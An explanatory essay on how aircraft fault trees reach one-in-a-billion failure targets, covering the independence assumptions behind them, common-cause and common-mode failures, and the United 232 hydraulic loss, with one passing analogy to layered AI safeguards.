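# Independence assumptions and common-mode failures in quantified aircraft fault trees

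## How a fault tree reaches one in a billion per flight hour

As part of certification, an aircraft manufacturer carries out a system safety assessment to show that failures of on-board equipment, such as hydraulics, electrical power, instruments and flight controls, will not bring the aircraft down. In the United States, section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards governs this assessment for large airliners, and European rules follow the same scheme. No single failure may lead to a condition that could destroy the aircraft, and any such condition must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour.

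Few pieces of equipment come near a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour on their own. Manufacturers reach it by installing several channels that can each perform the same function, and multiplying their failure probabilities. A fault tree is a diagram that shows which probabilities to multiply and which to add. The multiplication is correct only if the channels fail independently. Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they put several imperfect safeguards around one model and count on them not to fail together.

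### Failure conditions and their severity

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Its current guide to the rule is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B. A manufacturer may follow the guide or propose another method.

The analysis starts from failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all electrical power in flight. A failure condition is defined by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, regardless of which parts broke. Engineers find these conditions through a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the functions of the aircraft and its systems and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. They must also consider combinations, since two conditions that are each minor can be catastrophic together.

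Every failure condition then gets a severity class, which limits how often the condition may occur. The FAA circular gives the following scale.

| Severity | Typical effect | Must be at least | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
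| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to work reliably, a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

An extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type. For the two strictest classes, the FAA counts a calculated probability up to three times the numerical limit as "on the order of" that limit, so 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour can pass. It may accept a larger factor case by case.

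### The British origin of 10⁻⁹

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde, and the FAA recounts the reasoning in a historical appendix. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. They estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes together. At first they set no number for individual catastrophic conditions.

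A ceiling on the total proved awkward to apply. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the former association of European regulators, explained why in its own version of the guidance, JAA's *System Design and Analysis*: nobody can say whether an aircraft meets the total until somebody has analysed all its systems numerically and added up the results. So the regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

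10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

In the JAA text, the figure of 100 failure conditions is assumed "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 500 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, it would pass every individual test but exceed the intended total fivefold. It would stay within the total if most of the conditions were far below the limit.

The United States adopted the British figures in the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982). That circular used three probability classes and let their numerical ranges overlap because the underlying estimates are inexact. The present circular has more classes but keeps the same values. The FAA justifies keeping them on the grounds that aircraft designed under the whole regime, including its qualitative rules, have proved acceptably safe in service. That service record is a better defence of 10⁻⁹ than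 the derivation, but it supports the regime as a whole and is little evidence that any particular calculated 10⁻⁹ is true.

### Fault trees, gates and minimal cut sets

Engineers in American missile and aerospace programmes developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s. NASA, the US space agency, then largely abandoned it. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recall in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early calculation for the Apollo moon programme gave an unacceptably low chance of success, which led NASA to avoid quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Their handbook is still a clear account of the technique.

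The analyst starts with one unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards to its immediate causes. For example, if no water comes from a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. A burst main may be responsible, but jumping straight to it risks missing the causes in between. The analyst then finds the immediate causes of each cause, and continues until reaching basic events, for which failure data exist or further detail would not matter.

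Gates connect the levels of the tree. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input occurs. For example, a valve may be shut because its hardware failed, somebody left it shut, or a test is under way. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all the inputs occur. In one example from the handbook, an electrical supply line fed by two fuel cells and a battery loses power only if all three fail.

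A finished tree can have many layers, so analysts reduce it to minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but no longer do so if any one of them is removed. If the top event needs A together with either B or C, the minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. A set with only one member is a single failure that can cause the top event by itself, which the rule forbids for catastrophic conditions no matter how improbable the failure is.

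The arithmetic follows the gates. For an AND gate with two inputs the general formula is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If A and B are independent, the occurrence of A leaves the probability of B unchanged, and the formula becomes P(A) × P(B). For an OR gate,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

When the probabilities are small, the last term is negligible, and analysts omit it, which makes the estimate slightly conservative. They then approximate the probability of the top event by multiplying the event probabilities within each minimal cut set and adding the products. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider this accurate to within about 10 percent as long as the basic event probabilities stay below 0.1. Some large trees have more than a million minimal cut sets, and the software drops those with probabilities below a threshold such as 10⁻¹².

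Each basic event needs a probability of its own. For a component with a constant failure rate λ, the probability of failure during a time t is

P = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

where the approximation holds for λt below about 0.1. The constant rate is itself an assumption. It describes a component after its early defects have shown up and before it wears out. Ideally λ comes from service records of the same component in the same use; failing that, analysts turn to similar components, laboratory life tests, suppliers' data and, last on the handbook's list, standard reliability tables. Events outside the aircraft's systems can enter the tree as well. The FAA publishes accepted values for some of them, including 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for a fire in a cargo compartment, but it usually expects a probability of 1 for conditions the aircraft is designed to meet, such as ordinary icing.

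The sum includes only the failures that the analyst put in the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that a fault tree is a qualitative model that is convenient to quantify, and that it covers only the faults the analyst judged realistic. The sum can therefore be calculated to two significant figures and still omit the most important cause of failure.

### Two channels, one multiplication

Take a function whose loss would be catastrophic, and give it two identical channels, either of which can do the whole job. Each channel fails at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 33,000 hours. Both work at the start of a one-hour flight. The fault tree is a single AND gate with two inputs, it has one minimal cut set, and the answer is

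(3 × 10⁻⁵) × (3 × 10⁻⁵) = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is just inside the limit of 10⁻⁹. One channel alone would exceed it by a factor of 30,000. Nearly all of the claimed safety therefore comes from the second multiplication, without any measurement of how often the two channels fail together.

For two channels, the probability per flight hour that both fail grows in proportion to the length of the flight, because the second channel has longer to fail after the first. On a flight of 2.5 hours, each channel fails with probability 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, and both fail with probability 5.6 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by 2.5 gives 2.25 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is now over the nominal limit but within the factor of three.

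For this reason the FAA prescribes an average. The manufacturer estimates the duration and phases of a typical flight for the aircraft type and calculates the probability of the failure condition on that flight, averaging over a series of flights if the probability changes from one to the next. It then divides by the flight's length in hours. If the failure condition matters only during one phase, such as landing, the manufacturer applies a stricter rule and divides the probability per flight by one hour. Dividing by the full flight length would make the same landing system look ten times safer on a ten-hour flight than on a one-hour flight.

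### Latent failures and exposure time

The example assumed that both channels were working at take-off, but often nobody can be sure of that. A latent failure is one that nobody detects when it occurs, such as the failure of a standby battery that the aircraft has not yet needed. It can persist over many flights until an inspection or test reveals it. The calculation then uses the exposure time, which is the time between one confirmation that the part works and the next.

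An appendix to the FAA circular contains a worked example of a fault tree for an imaginary system with an average flight of 2.5 hours. One of the tree's minimal cut sets consists of two latent failures and one active failure, which must happen during the flight in question.

| Event | Failure rate per hour | Exposure time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A002 (active) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
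| L001 (latent) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 hours | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| L002 (latent) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The product is

(5 × 10⁻⁵) × (4 × 10⁻³) × (5 × 10⁻⁴) = 10⁻¹⁰ per flight

which comes to 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour. L001 breaks down at only a fifth of the rate of A002, yet it is 80 times as likely to be present on a given flight, because it has 1,000 hours in which to happen unseen. If the crew could check both latent items before every departure, their exposure times would shrink to 2.5 hours and the product would fall by a factor of 16,000. Going the other way, an airline that inspected for L001 every 5,000 hours instead of every 1,000 would make the combination about five times as likely without touching the design. Inspection intervals are thus part of the safety claim, and where the claim depends on them they can become mandatory maintenance tasks.

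The appendix uses the full exposure time for each latent failure, as though every flight were the last before the inspection. For a standby part that is tested periodically, Stamatelatos and colleagues use half the test interval, which is the average exposure time over the cycle. That convention would reduce the value for the triple failure to roughly a quarter of the one above.

In the same example, the imaginary system meets the 10⁻⁹ target but still fails the regulation. Its seven minimal cut sets add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. Nearly half of that, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour averaged over the fleet, comes from one pair, L001 and an active component that fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour. About one flight in 250 would take off with L001 already failed. On those flights, failure of the active component alone would be catastrophic, and the hourly risk would be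 a hundred times the limit.

Separate rules therefore apply to catastrophic pairs in which one failure can stay latent for more than one flight. The probability that the latent failure is present must be at most 1 in 1,000, and the failures that would complete the catastrophe must have a combined rate on the order of 10⁻⁵ per hour or less. L001 exceeds the first limit, at 4 in 1,000. Another pair exceeds the second because A002 fails at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Before relying on either limit, the manufacturer must show that it could not practically have designed out the latent pair, for instance by adding a monitor. These limits do not apply to the triple failure, which requires two more failures after the latent one.

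### Why no test can confirm the result

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A hundred aircraft flying continuously would take more than 1,100 years to accumulate that many hours, and even a billion hours without a failure would not establish the claimed rate with much confidence.

If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures occur, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance equal to 0.05. For large n the bound is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the binomial model behind such tests, in which every run has the same probability of failure. The same bound works for continuous operation, with hours in place of trials, so getting it down to 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about three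 billion failure-free hours. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of long-term space habitats, applies the bound in this form and notes that aviation does not demonstrate its 10⁻⁹ by a billion failure-free hours.

Real test programmes are far too small to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) puts flight testing before certification at perhaps 1,000 flights, against 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in the life of a successful type. A thousand flights without a failure put an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the probability of failure per flight. The Airbus A320 family had made 62 million flights by then, and even if none had involved a particular failure, the bound for that failure would be only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. Nuclear engineers have the same problem with less demanding targets. One target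 for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B power station was a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that demonstrating this with classical statistics takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* offers a partial solution. It argues that, at certification, a regulator needs enough confidence only for the first six months and the few aircraft then in service, rather than for the type's whole life. Careful development gives some prior reason to think the software is free of faults, the test flights add a little, and each failure-free period in service then supports confidence in the next, larger one. This is a sensible account of how trust in an aircraft grows, but it gives no direct measurement of 10⁻⁹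 at the start, when the manufacturer has to make the claim.

A fault tree replaces a failure rate too low to measure with several that engineers can measure. If a channel fails at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, running 100 units on the bench for six weeks gives about 100,000 hours of testing and an expected three failures. If two such channels fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is the square of that rate, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Bench tests of separate units cannot check the assumption of independence, because they don't show what might disable both channels on the same aircraft.

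### What the regulator claims for the number

The FAA offers numerical values such as one in a billion per flight hour as guidelines for use alongside engineering and operational judgment. A design that meets them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. If experience shows that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not make the design compliant. A catastrophic condition must also not result from a single failure, and the FAA counts any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

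The probability values apply to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and the FAA states that they do not represent its goals or expectations for accident rates. A fleet that flew 10⁹ hours with a hundred catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, would have about a hundred catastrophic accidents.

Large parts of the risk are never quantified. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to quantify errors by flight crews or maintenance staff, so analysts assume that people carry out reasonable tasks correctly, provided that specialists have checked that they can. Software errors are also left unquantified because, according to the JAA guidance, nobody can feasibly assess how many remain in a program after development and testing. The guidance relies instead on discipline in how the software is written and verified. Under the same guidance,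 service experience without an occurrence may be extensive, "but it can never be enough" to excuse a catastrophic single failure mode.

The FAA does not always require a detailed calculation. In its 1982 circular, it generally expected the simultaneous failure of two reliable, independent systems, each with its own internal duplicate, to be extremely improbable in very simple installations. The current circular also permits a purely qualitative judgment for simple and conventional designs, based on their redundancy, the isolation between channels and the technology's record. With or without a calculation, the conclusion depends on the channels being independent. The FAA lists fault independence, along with failure rates and exposure times, among the assumptions a manufacturer must identify and justify, and it describes a separate study, common mode analysis, for confirming that independence.

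## What independence means, and what happens to the product without it

Two failures A and B are independent if P(B given A) = P(B), meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. The probability for an AND gate is P(A) × P(B given A), which simplifies to P(A) × P(B) only if the failures are independent. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, calls two failures positively dependent when each makes the other more likely, and negatively dependent when each makes the other less likely. Negative dependence can occur when two machines heat or shake each other, because stopping one for repair reduces the heat or vibration on the other. In safety work, positive dependence is usually the concern.

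In the example, each of the two identical channels fails with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵ on a one-hour flight, and the product is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Positive dependence raises the joint probability above this product, to at most 3 × 10⁻⁵, since both channels cannot fail more often than one of them does. The upper bound is 33,000 times the lower. Zio derives these bounds for the general case in *Dependent Failures*. To keep the joint probability at or below 10⁻⁹, P(B given A) must stay below about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, which means the second channel may fail on only about one in 30,000 of the flights on which the first fails.

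Positive dependence between failures lowers the probability at an OR gate, because the failures overlap more often and the chance of at least one of them goes down. As Zio points out, an analyst who assumes independence is therefore pessimistic about components in series and optimistic about components in parallel. The error is unsafe at the AND gates, which produce the very small probabilities.

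Assuming independence can make a calculated failure probability far too low. A training course for aircraft safety analysts, R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *Common Cause Failures* (2008), describes an airliner with three electrical generating channels, each of which failed on about 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ of flights. If the channels failed independently, the probability of losing all three would be the cube of that, 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight. In service, total loss was several hundred times as frequent, at a few times 10⁻⁷ per flight. Two independent channels would have given 9 × 10⁻⁷, so the third channel added very little protection. Undetected faults can contribute to such a gap, but the course attributes most of it to channels that did not fail independently.

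### Kinds of dependent failure

A common cause failure is the failure of two or more channels from a shared cause. Rausand divides the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why a component failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. For example, moisture might be the root cause and a shared equipment bay the coupling factor. To find coupling factors, analysts look for similarities between components, such as the same design, hardware, software, installers, maintenance staff, procedures, environment or location.

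Failures that share a cause can happen at different times. In Rausand's example, rising humidity in a production room makes all the gas detectors there more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart. Industries disagree on how close together the failures must be to count. One nuclear industry definition requires them to exist simultaneously or within a short interval, while a NASA definition covers the whole mission. On an aircraft, a second failure from the same cause can occur at any point during a latent failure's exposure time, so the relevant window may be hundreds of flights long.

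A common mode failure is a common cause failure in which the channels fail in the same way, typically because they are alike. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates describe a test flight on which the stall recovery system operated by mistake just after take-off. The system had two channels, each with a microswitch on the wing's leading-edge slat, and somebody had rigged both switches wrongly. Both channels therefore behaved as if the slats were retracted, and the system pushed the control column forward. Older writers use "common mode" for all common cause failures. Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, applies it to any failure of many components from a single cause, such as an earthquake.

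In a cascading failure, the loss of one channel makes the next more likely to fail, usually by shifting load onto it. Generators that share an aircraft's electrical demand are an obvious candidate. If the surviving channel's failure rate rises by a factor m, R.G.W. Cherry & Associates multiply the joint probability by m:

P(both fail) = λ₁ × λ₂ × m × t²

The two-channel example has so little margin that m = 1.2 would take it past 10⁻⁹. Some definitions of common cause failure exclude cascades because the later failures result from the first one, not directly from the shared cause. The FAA tells manufacturers to consider cascading effects together with common causes. Under either classification, P(B given A) is too high for the AND gate to treat A and B as independent, but the distinction affects the remedy. Spare capacity in each channel helps against a cascade but not against two wrongly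 rigged switches.

Channels may also share a single element. On one aircraft, the crew shut down every generator because the frequency readings were out of tolerance, and engineers later found that the one meter serving all the generators was faulty. In Zio's numerical example, fourteen parallel components each fail with probability 0.2, so if they fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If all fourteen run off one power supply that fails with probability 10⁻⁵, the system's failure probability rises to about 10⁻⁵, and adding a fifteenth component would barely reduce it.

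Apostolakis found the same limit in a calculation for nuclear reactor protection channels. Each channel fails independently at a rate of 0.1 per year, a shared cause disables all of them at 0.01 per year, and staff test them every tenth of a year. Between tests, the probability of losing every channel to independent failures is 10⁻⁴ with two channels, 10⁻⁶ with three and 10⁻⁸ with four. The probability of losing them all to the shared cause is 10⁻³ however many channels there are. These rates were assumptions, and engineers now estimate the shared fraction of failures, the beta factor, from operating records. Whatever the fraction, adding channels barely reduces the total probability of losing them all once the shared cause dominates.

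### Conditions that vary from hour to hour

Channels are also dependent when both are more likely to fail in the same hours, even if no single event ever strikes both and neither affects the other.

Suppose that each channel's probability of failure, p, depends on conditions such as temperature, vibration or the quality of the electrical supply. Within any given condition the channels fail independently, so the probability that both fail is p². Over all hours, the joint probability is the average of p², written E[p²]. The square of the average, E[p]², is what the fault tree uses. The definition of variance connects the two:

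E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

Variance is never negative, so any variation that the channels share makes the true figure higher than the product.

To put numbers on this, let each channel of the running example fail with probability 10⁻³ in 1 percent of hours and 2.02 × 10⁻⁵ in the rest. The average has not changed:

0.01 × 10⁻³ + 0.99 × (2.02 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵

The joint probability has:

0.01 × (10⁻³)² + 0.99 × (2.02 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 1.04 × 10⁻⁸

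This is nearly twelve times the 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the fault tree and ten times the limit. About 96 percent of the double failures fall in the bad 1 percent of hours.

The conditional probability shows why. Bad hours are rare, but they account for a third of each channel's failures (10⁻⁵ out of 3 × 10⁻⁵). Once the first channel has failed, there is a one in three chance that this is a bad hour, and the second channel's probability of failure is therefore

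⅓ × 10⁻³ + ⅔ × (2.02 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁴

instead of 3 × 10⁻⁵. An engineer who examined both broken units afterwards might find two unrelated faults.

Bench tests of single units would not reveal the problem. If the tests reproduced the full mix of conditions, they would give the correct average of 3 × 10⁻⁵, but squaring that average would still give the wrong result for the pair. If they reproduced only the ordinary hours, they would give 2.02 × 10⁻⁵, and the fault tree would show an even lower 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

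By the same identity, the joint probability stays within 10⁻⁹ only if the variance is no more than 10⁻¹⁰, which is a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵, or a third of the average. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates describe a component that wears out, with a failure rate that climbs from 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour when the aircraft enters service to 5 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 hours. If both channels keep their original components, the chance of a double failure on a one-hour flight rises by a factor of 6.25 over that period. Yet if the rate climbed steadily, the average chance of a double failure would exceed the product of the two channels' average probabilities by only about 6 percent. Slow drift like this raises the average far less than rare, severe conditions do.

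When the channels differ, the covariance of their two failure probabilities replaces the variance. Channels that are more likely to fail under different conditions can have zero or negative covariance, which is the mathematical case for diversity. Eckhardt and Lee based a well-known model of redundant software on this identity, with inputs of varying difficulty in place of good and bad hours.

### One uncertain failure rate for both channels

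A less familiar source of error is that nobody knows a channel's failure rate exactly. Two identical channels have the same true rate, so an analyst who underestimates it for one underestimates it by the same amount for the other.

Suppose an analyst believes the rate is either 1 × 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁵, with equal probability. The mean rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵, and its square is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. But the joint probability is 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ in one case and 25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the other, so its mean is 13 × 10⁻¹⁰. The variance identity applies again, this time to the spread of the analyst's belief.

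Nuclear engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, a term that goes back to a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan. It arises because reliable components seldom fail, so analysts pool the records of similar ones and use the same estimate for all of them. Song and Kim (2023), in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, work out its size for two common ways of describing the uncertainty. One is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Analysts usually state its width as an error factor, EF, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median:

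EF = e^(1.645σ)

For n identical channels, the mean of the product exceeds the product of the means by the ratio

R = e^(n(n−1)σ²/2)

| Error factor | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | 3.8 times |
| 5 | 2.6 times | 18 times |
| 10 | 7.1 times | 357 times |

With an error factor of 10, the running example comes to 6.4 × 10⁻⁹, which exceeds even the FAA's tolerance of three times the limit. The correction grows very quickly with the number of channels, so it cancels much of the apparent benefit of a third identical channel.

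The three-channel figures are somewhat suspect because they depend on the assumed distribution. Song and Kim compare the lognormal with a gamma distribution of the same mean and variance. The two give identical ratios for two channels, but for three channels at an error factor of 10, their gamma formula gives about 94 and the lognormal gives 357. The difference comes from the far upper tail, which is the small probability that the component is far less reliable than anyone thinks. Data on reliable components provide almost no information about that tail.

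Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, notes that in risk studies of whole nuclear plants, allowing for the correlation has usually changed the total very little, because many different kinds of failure contribute to it and because plants collect their own data. This does not hold for a catastrophic condition that depends mainly on two or three identical channels. Choi also warns that software may discard a combination of failures as negligible before anyone applies the correction. A triple failure calculated at 5 × 10⁻¹³ would fall below a cut-off of 10⁻¹², but at an error factor of 10 its corrected mean would be about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

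Variation in the conditions both channels share and uncertainty about their failure rate obey the same equation but need different treatment. Hours in bad conditions cause additional double failures, and collecting more data doesn't prevent them. Uncertainty about the rate doesn't affect how often the channels fail. If the true rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ and conditions are constant, they fail together at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The correction for uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. A bench test that ends with three failures fixes the rate to within a factor of roughly three, so the two-channel correction is modest. The FAA recognises that failure rates are imprecise and wants manufacturers to allow for this conservatively.

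### The no-single-failure rule

The current text of section 25.1309, set out in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), limits the probability of a catastrophic failure condition and separately states that such a condition "must not result from a single failure". A component with a proven failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour would be well within the probability limit, but it would still break the second rule if its failure alone could cause a catastrophic condition.

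The rule's scope depends on what counts as a single failure. The FAA circular treats several failures as one if they "cannot be shown to be independent from each other". Two channels in separate boxes, with separate part numbers and separate lines in the fault tree, therefore count as one failure until the manufacturer shows otherwise. If losing both together would be catastrophic, the design does not comply, even if the calculated probability is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The circular similarly defines redundancy as more than one *independent* means of performing a function. The circular does not have the force of law, and its definition of a single failure is not among the definitions that the FAA added to the regulation.

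The rule does not cover uncontained engine rotor failures, debris from propellers or certain jams of the flight controls, which other regulations address. The FAA may also accept that a failure is not foreseeable if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur. Manufacturers cannot use probabilities to make that case.

In 2024 the FAA also adopted a rule on systems that affect the loads on an aircraft's structure, such as those that soften the effect of gusts. Bombardier, Airbus and the Canadian regulator wanted the rule to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable, while Boeing wanted them included. The FAA kept them in, citing its long-standing position that a single failure cannot be accepted as extremely improbable, and judged that excluding them would reduce safety. The corresponding European rule does not explicitly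 mention single failures.

The FAA's position is reasonable because a claim that one part fails less than once in a billion hours rests on a single estimate, with no second channel to limit the damage if the estimate is wrong. It is also reasonable to place the burden of proof on the manufacturer. With the bad hours described above, both channels fail about once in 100 million flight hours. If regulators had to demonstrate dependence before they could object, a fleet might fly for decades before a crash provided any evidence.

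### Can anyone show independence?

No two channels on the same aircraft could literally satisfy the definition. They are the same age, fly through the same weather and often have the same mechanics. Apostolakis argued that any common property creates some dependence, even just being in the same system, and that identifying every potential common mode failure is "simply impossible". Past records can guide prevention, but they cannot rule out a new kind of multiple failure peculiar to one design.

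Direct measurement is also impractical. To show with 95 percent confidence that P(B given A) is below 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, a manufacturer would need about 90,000 flight hours in which the first channel failed and the second did not. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, collecting them would take three billion hours, as long as testing the 10⁻⁹ claim itself.

In practice, manufacturers show independence by arguing for it. The FAA wants them to document that "adequate independence" exists, and "adequate" implies that independence is a matter of degree. Manufacturers look for ways in which one cause could affect several channels, including fire, leaking fluid, excessive voltage, loss of cooling and mistakes in design or maintenance, and they block those ways with separation, partitioning and isolation. This search is well suited to events that strike two channels at once. It is less suited to periods when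 shared conditions make several channels more likely to fail, because there is no single event to find. Testing equipment across the full range of heat, vibration and supply voltage helps limit how much the risk rises during such periods.

When a manufacturer cannot validate a critical assumption, the FAA wants either extra conservatism in the analysis or design, or a demonstration that the conclusion is insensitive to the uncertainty. An analysis that only multiplies the failure probabilities of two identical channels could hardly show this insensitivity. If one in every 1,000 failures of the first channel also disabled the second, the joint probability would rise from 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, thirty times the limit.

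## One physical event or maintenance error that disables every channel

In the 1980s, two three-engined American airliners each lost three redundant channels to one cause. On United Airlines flight 232, a broken engine disabled all three hydraulic systems. On Eastern Air Lines flight 855, mechanics had left the same small seals off all three engines. An analyst who multiplied the failure probabilities of three channels could have estimated the probability of either event at far below one in a billion per flight hour.

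### Hydraulic power on the DC-10

The main account of the United accident is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines Flight 232* (1990). The aircraft was a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, with one engine under each wing and one in the tail. Hydraulic pressure moved its control surfaces, and the pilots could not move them by hand.

The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems, each with its own fluid and its own engine to drive its pumps. Each control surface drew power from two of the systems, and the pilots could fly and land with any one of the three working. If an engine stopped, other pumps could transfer power to its hydraulic system from another without mixing the fluids. System 3 also had electric pumps, and in an emergency the crew could lower a small generator into the airstream to run one of them. None of these backups worked in a system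 that had lost its fluid.

Douglas, the manufacturer, also kept the hydraulic lines apart. System 1 ran down the left side of the fuselage and along the front of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. System 3 ran down the right side and along the back of the stabiliser. System 2 ran only behind the wings, to keep it clear of fragments from the wing engines. But each elevator, the hinged surface that pitches the nose up or down, took power from two systems, so lines from different systems had to come close together at every elevator, near the tail engine.

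In January 1970 the FAA required the DC-10 to have design features that would minimise hazardous damage if an engine rotor broke up. Douglas replied that July that it had isolated and arranged the engines and systems so that the chance of one failure affecting the others was "extremely remote". The FAA accepted this 16 days later. It did not publish a method for testing such claims, with details like the fragment sizes and angles to expect, until 1988.

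Douglas, the FAA and United all considered a total loss of hydraulic control too remote to need a procedure. In the simulator, United's pilots practised losing at most two of the three hydraulic systems.

An analyst of the hydraulic systems might have drawn this tree:

```
Loss of all hydraulic control
└── AND
    ├── System 1 fails
    ├── System 2 fails
    └── System 3 fails
```

Suppose each system fails once in 10,000 flight hours. This rate is an assumption for illustration, not a measured value. For a one-hour flight, the AND gate gives

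(10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹²

which is a thousand times lower than the limit of 10⁻⁹. Even if each system failed once in every 1,000 hours, the product would still be 10⁻⁹.

### One fan disk

On 19 July 1989, flight 232 was cruising at 37,000 feet with 296 people on board when the fan disk in the tail engine broke apart. The disk is the titanium hub that holds the large blades at the front of the engine. A manufacturing defect in the metal had started a crack that grew over 15,503 flights. The disk had passed six inspections, the last of them 760 flights before the accident, when the crack was about half an inch long and the inspector missed it.

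Titanium fragments cut the lines of systems 1 and 3 in the right half of the stabiliser. The force of the break-up tore away parts of system 2 just below the fan, where its pumps were attached to the engine. About a minute later, the control surfaces no longer moved under power. The pilots steered for 44 minutes with the thrust of the two wing engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft crashed on landing. The accident killed 111 people, and another passenger died of injuries 31 days later.

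The missing branch in the tree is a break-up of the tail engine that disables all three systems:

```
Loss of all hydraulic control
└── OR
    ├── AND: systems 1, 2 and 3 fail separately
    └── Tail engine breaks up and disables all three
```

An analyst who considered only pumps, valves and leaks would have missed this branch, because it begins with a flaw in an engine part. Its probability is the rate of such break-ups multiplied by the chance that one of them disables every system. That chance need not be small. Among the engine failures from 1976 to 1983 that the NTSB reviewed, 52 involved a broken disk, and 15 of those caused significant or severe damage to the aircraft. Again as an illustration, if the tail engine broke up once in 10 million flight hours and one break-up in ten disabled all the hydraulics, the new branch would contribute 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. That is ten times the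 limit and 10,000 times the product in the other branch.

One accident is not enough to establish the true rate, but it is enough to discredit 10⁻¹² per flight hour. Even if all wide-body airliners together had flown 100 million hours by 1989, the chance of even one such loss at that rate would have been 1 in 10,000.

Earlier accidents had also warned that one event could disable several hydraulic systems. In 1971 a Boeing 747 taking off from San Francisco struck a structure carrying approach lights and lost three of its four hydraulic systems. In 1981 the fan of a Lockheed L-1011's tail engine broke loose over Colts Neck, New Jersey, and disabled three of four systems. Both aircraft landed using the one system that remained. In 1985 a badly repaired pressure bulkhead burst on a 747 in Japan, damaging all four systems, and more than 500 people died.

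The NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems and recommended research into a backup with a different source of power. The landings of 1971 and 1981 suggest that a fourth system can be worth having if the damage does not reach its lines. Using different designs for the hydraulic systems would not have helped flight 232, because any line in the path of the fragments would have lost its fluid.

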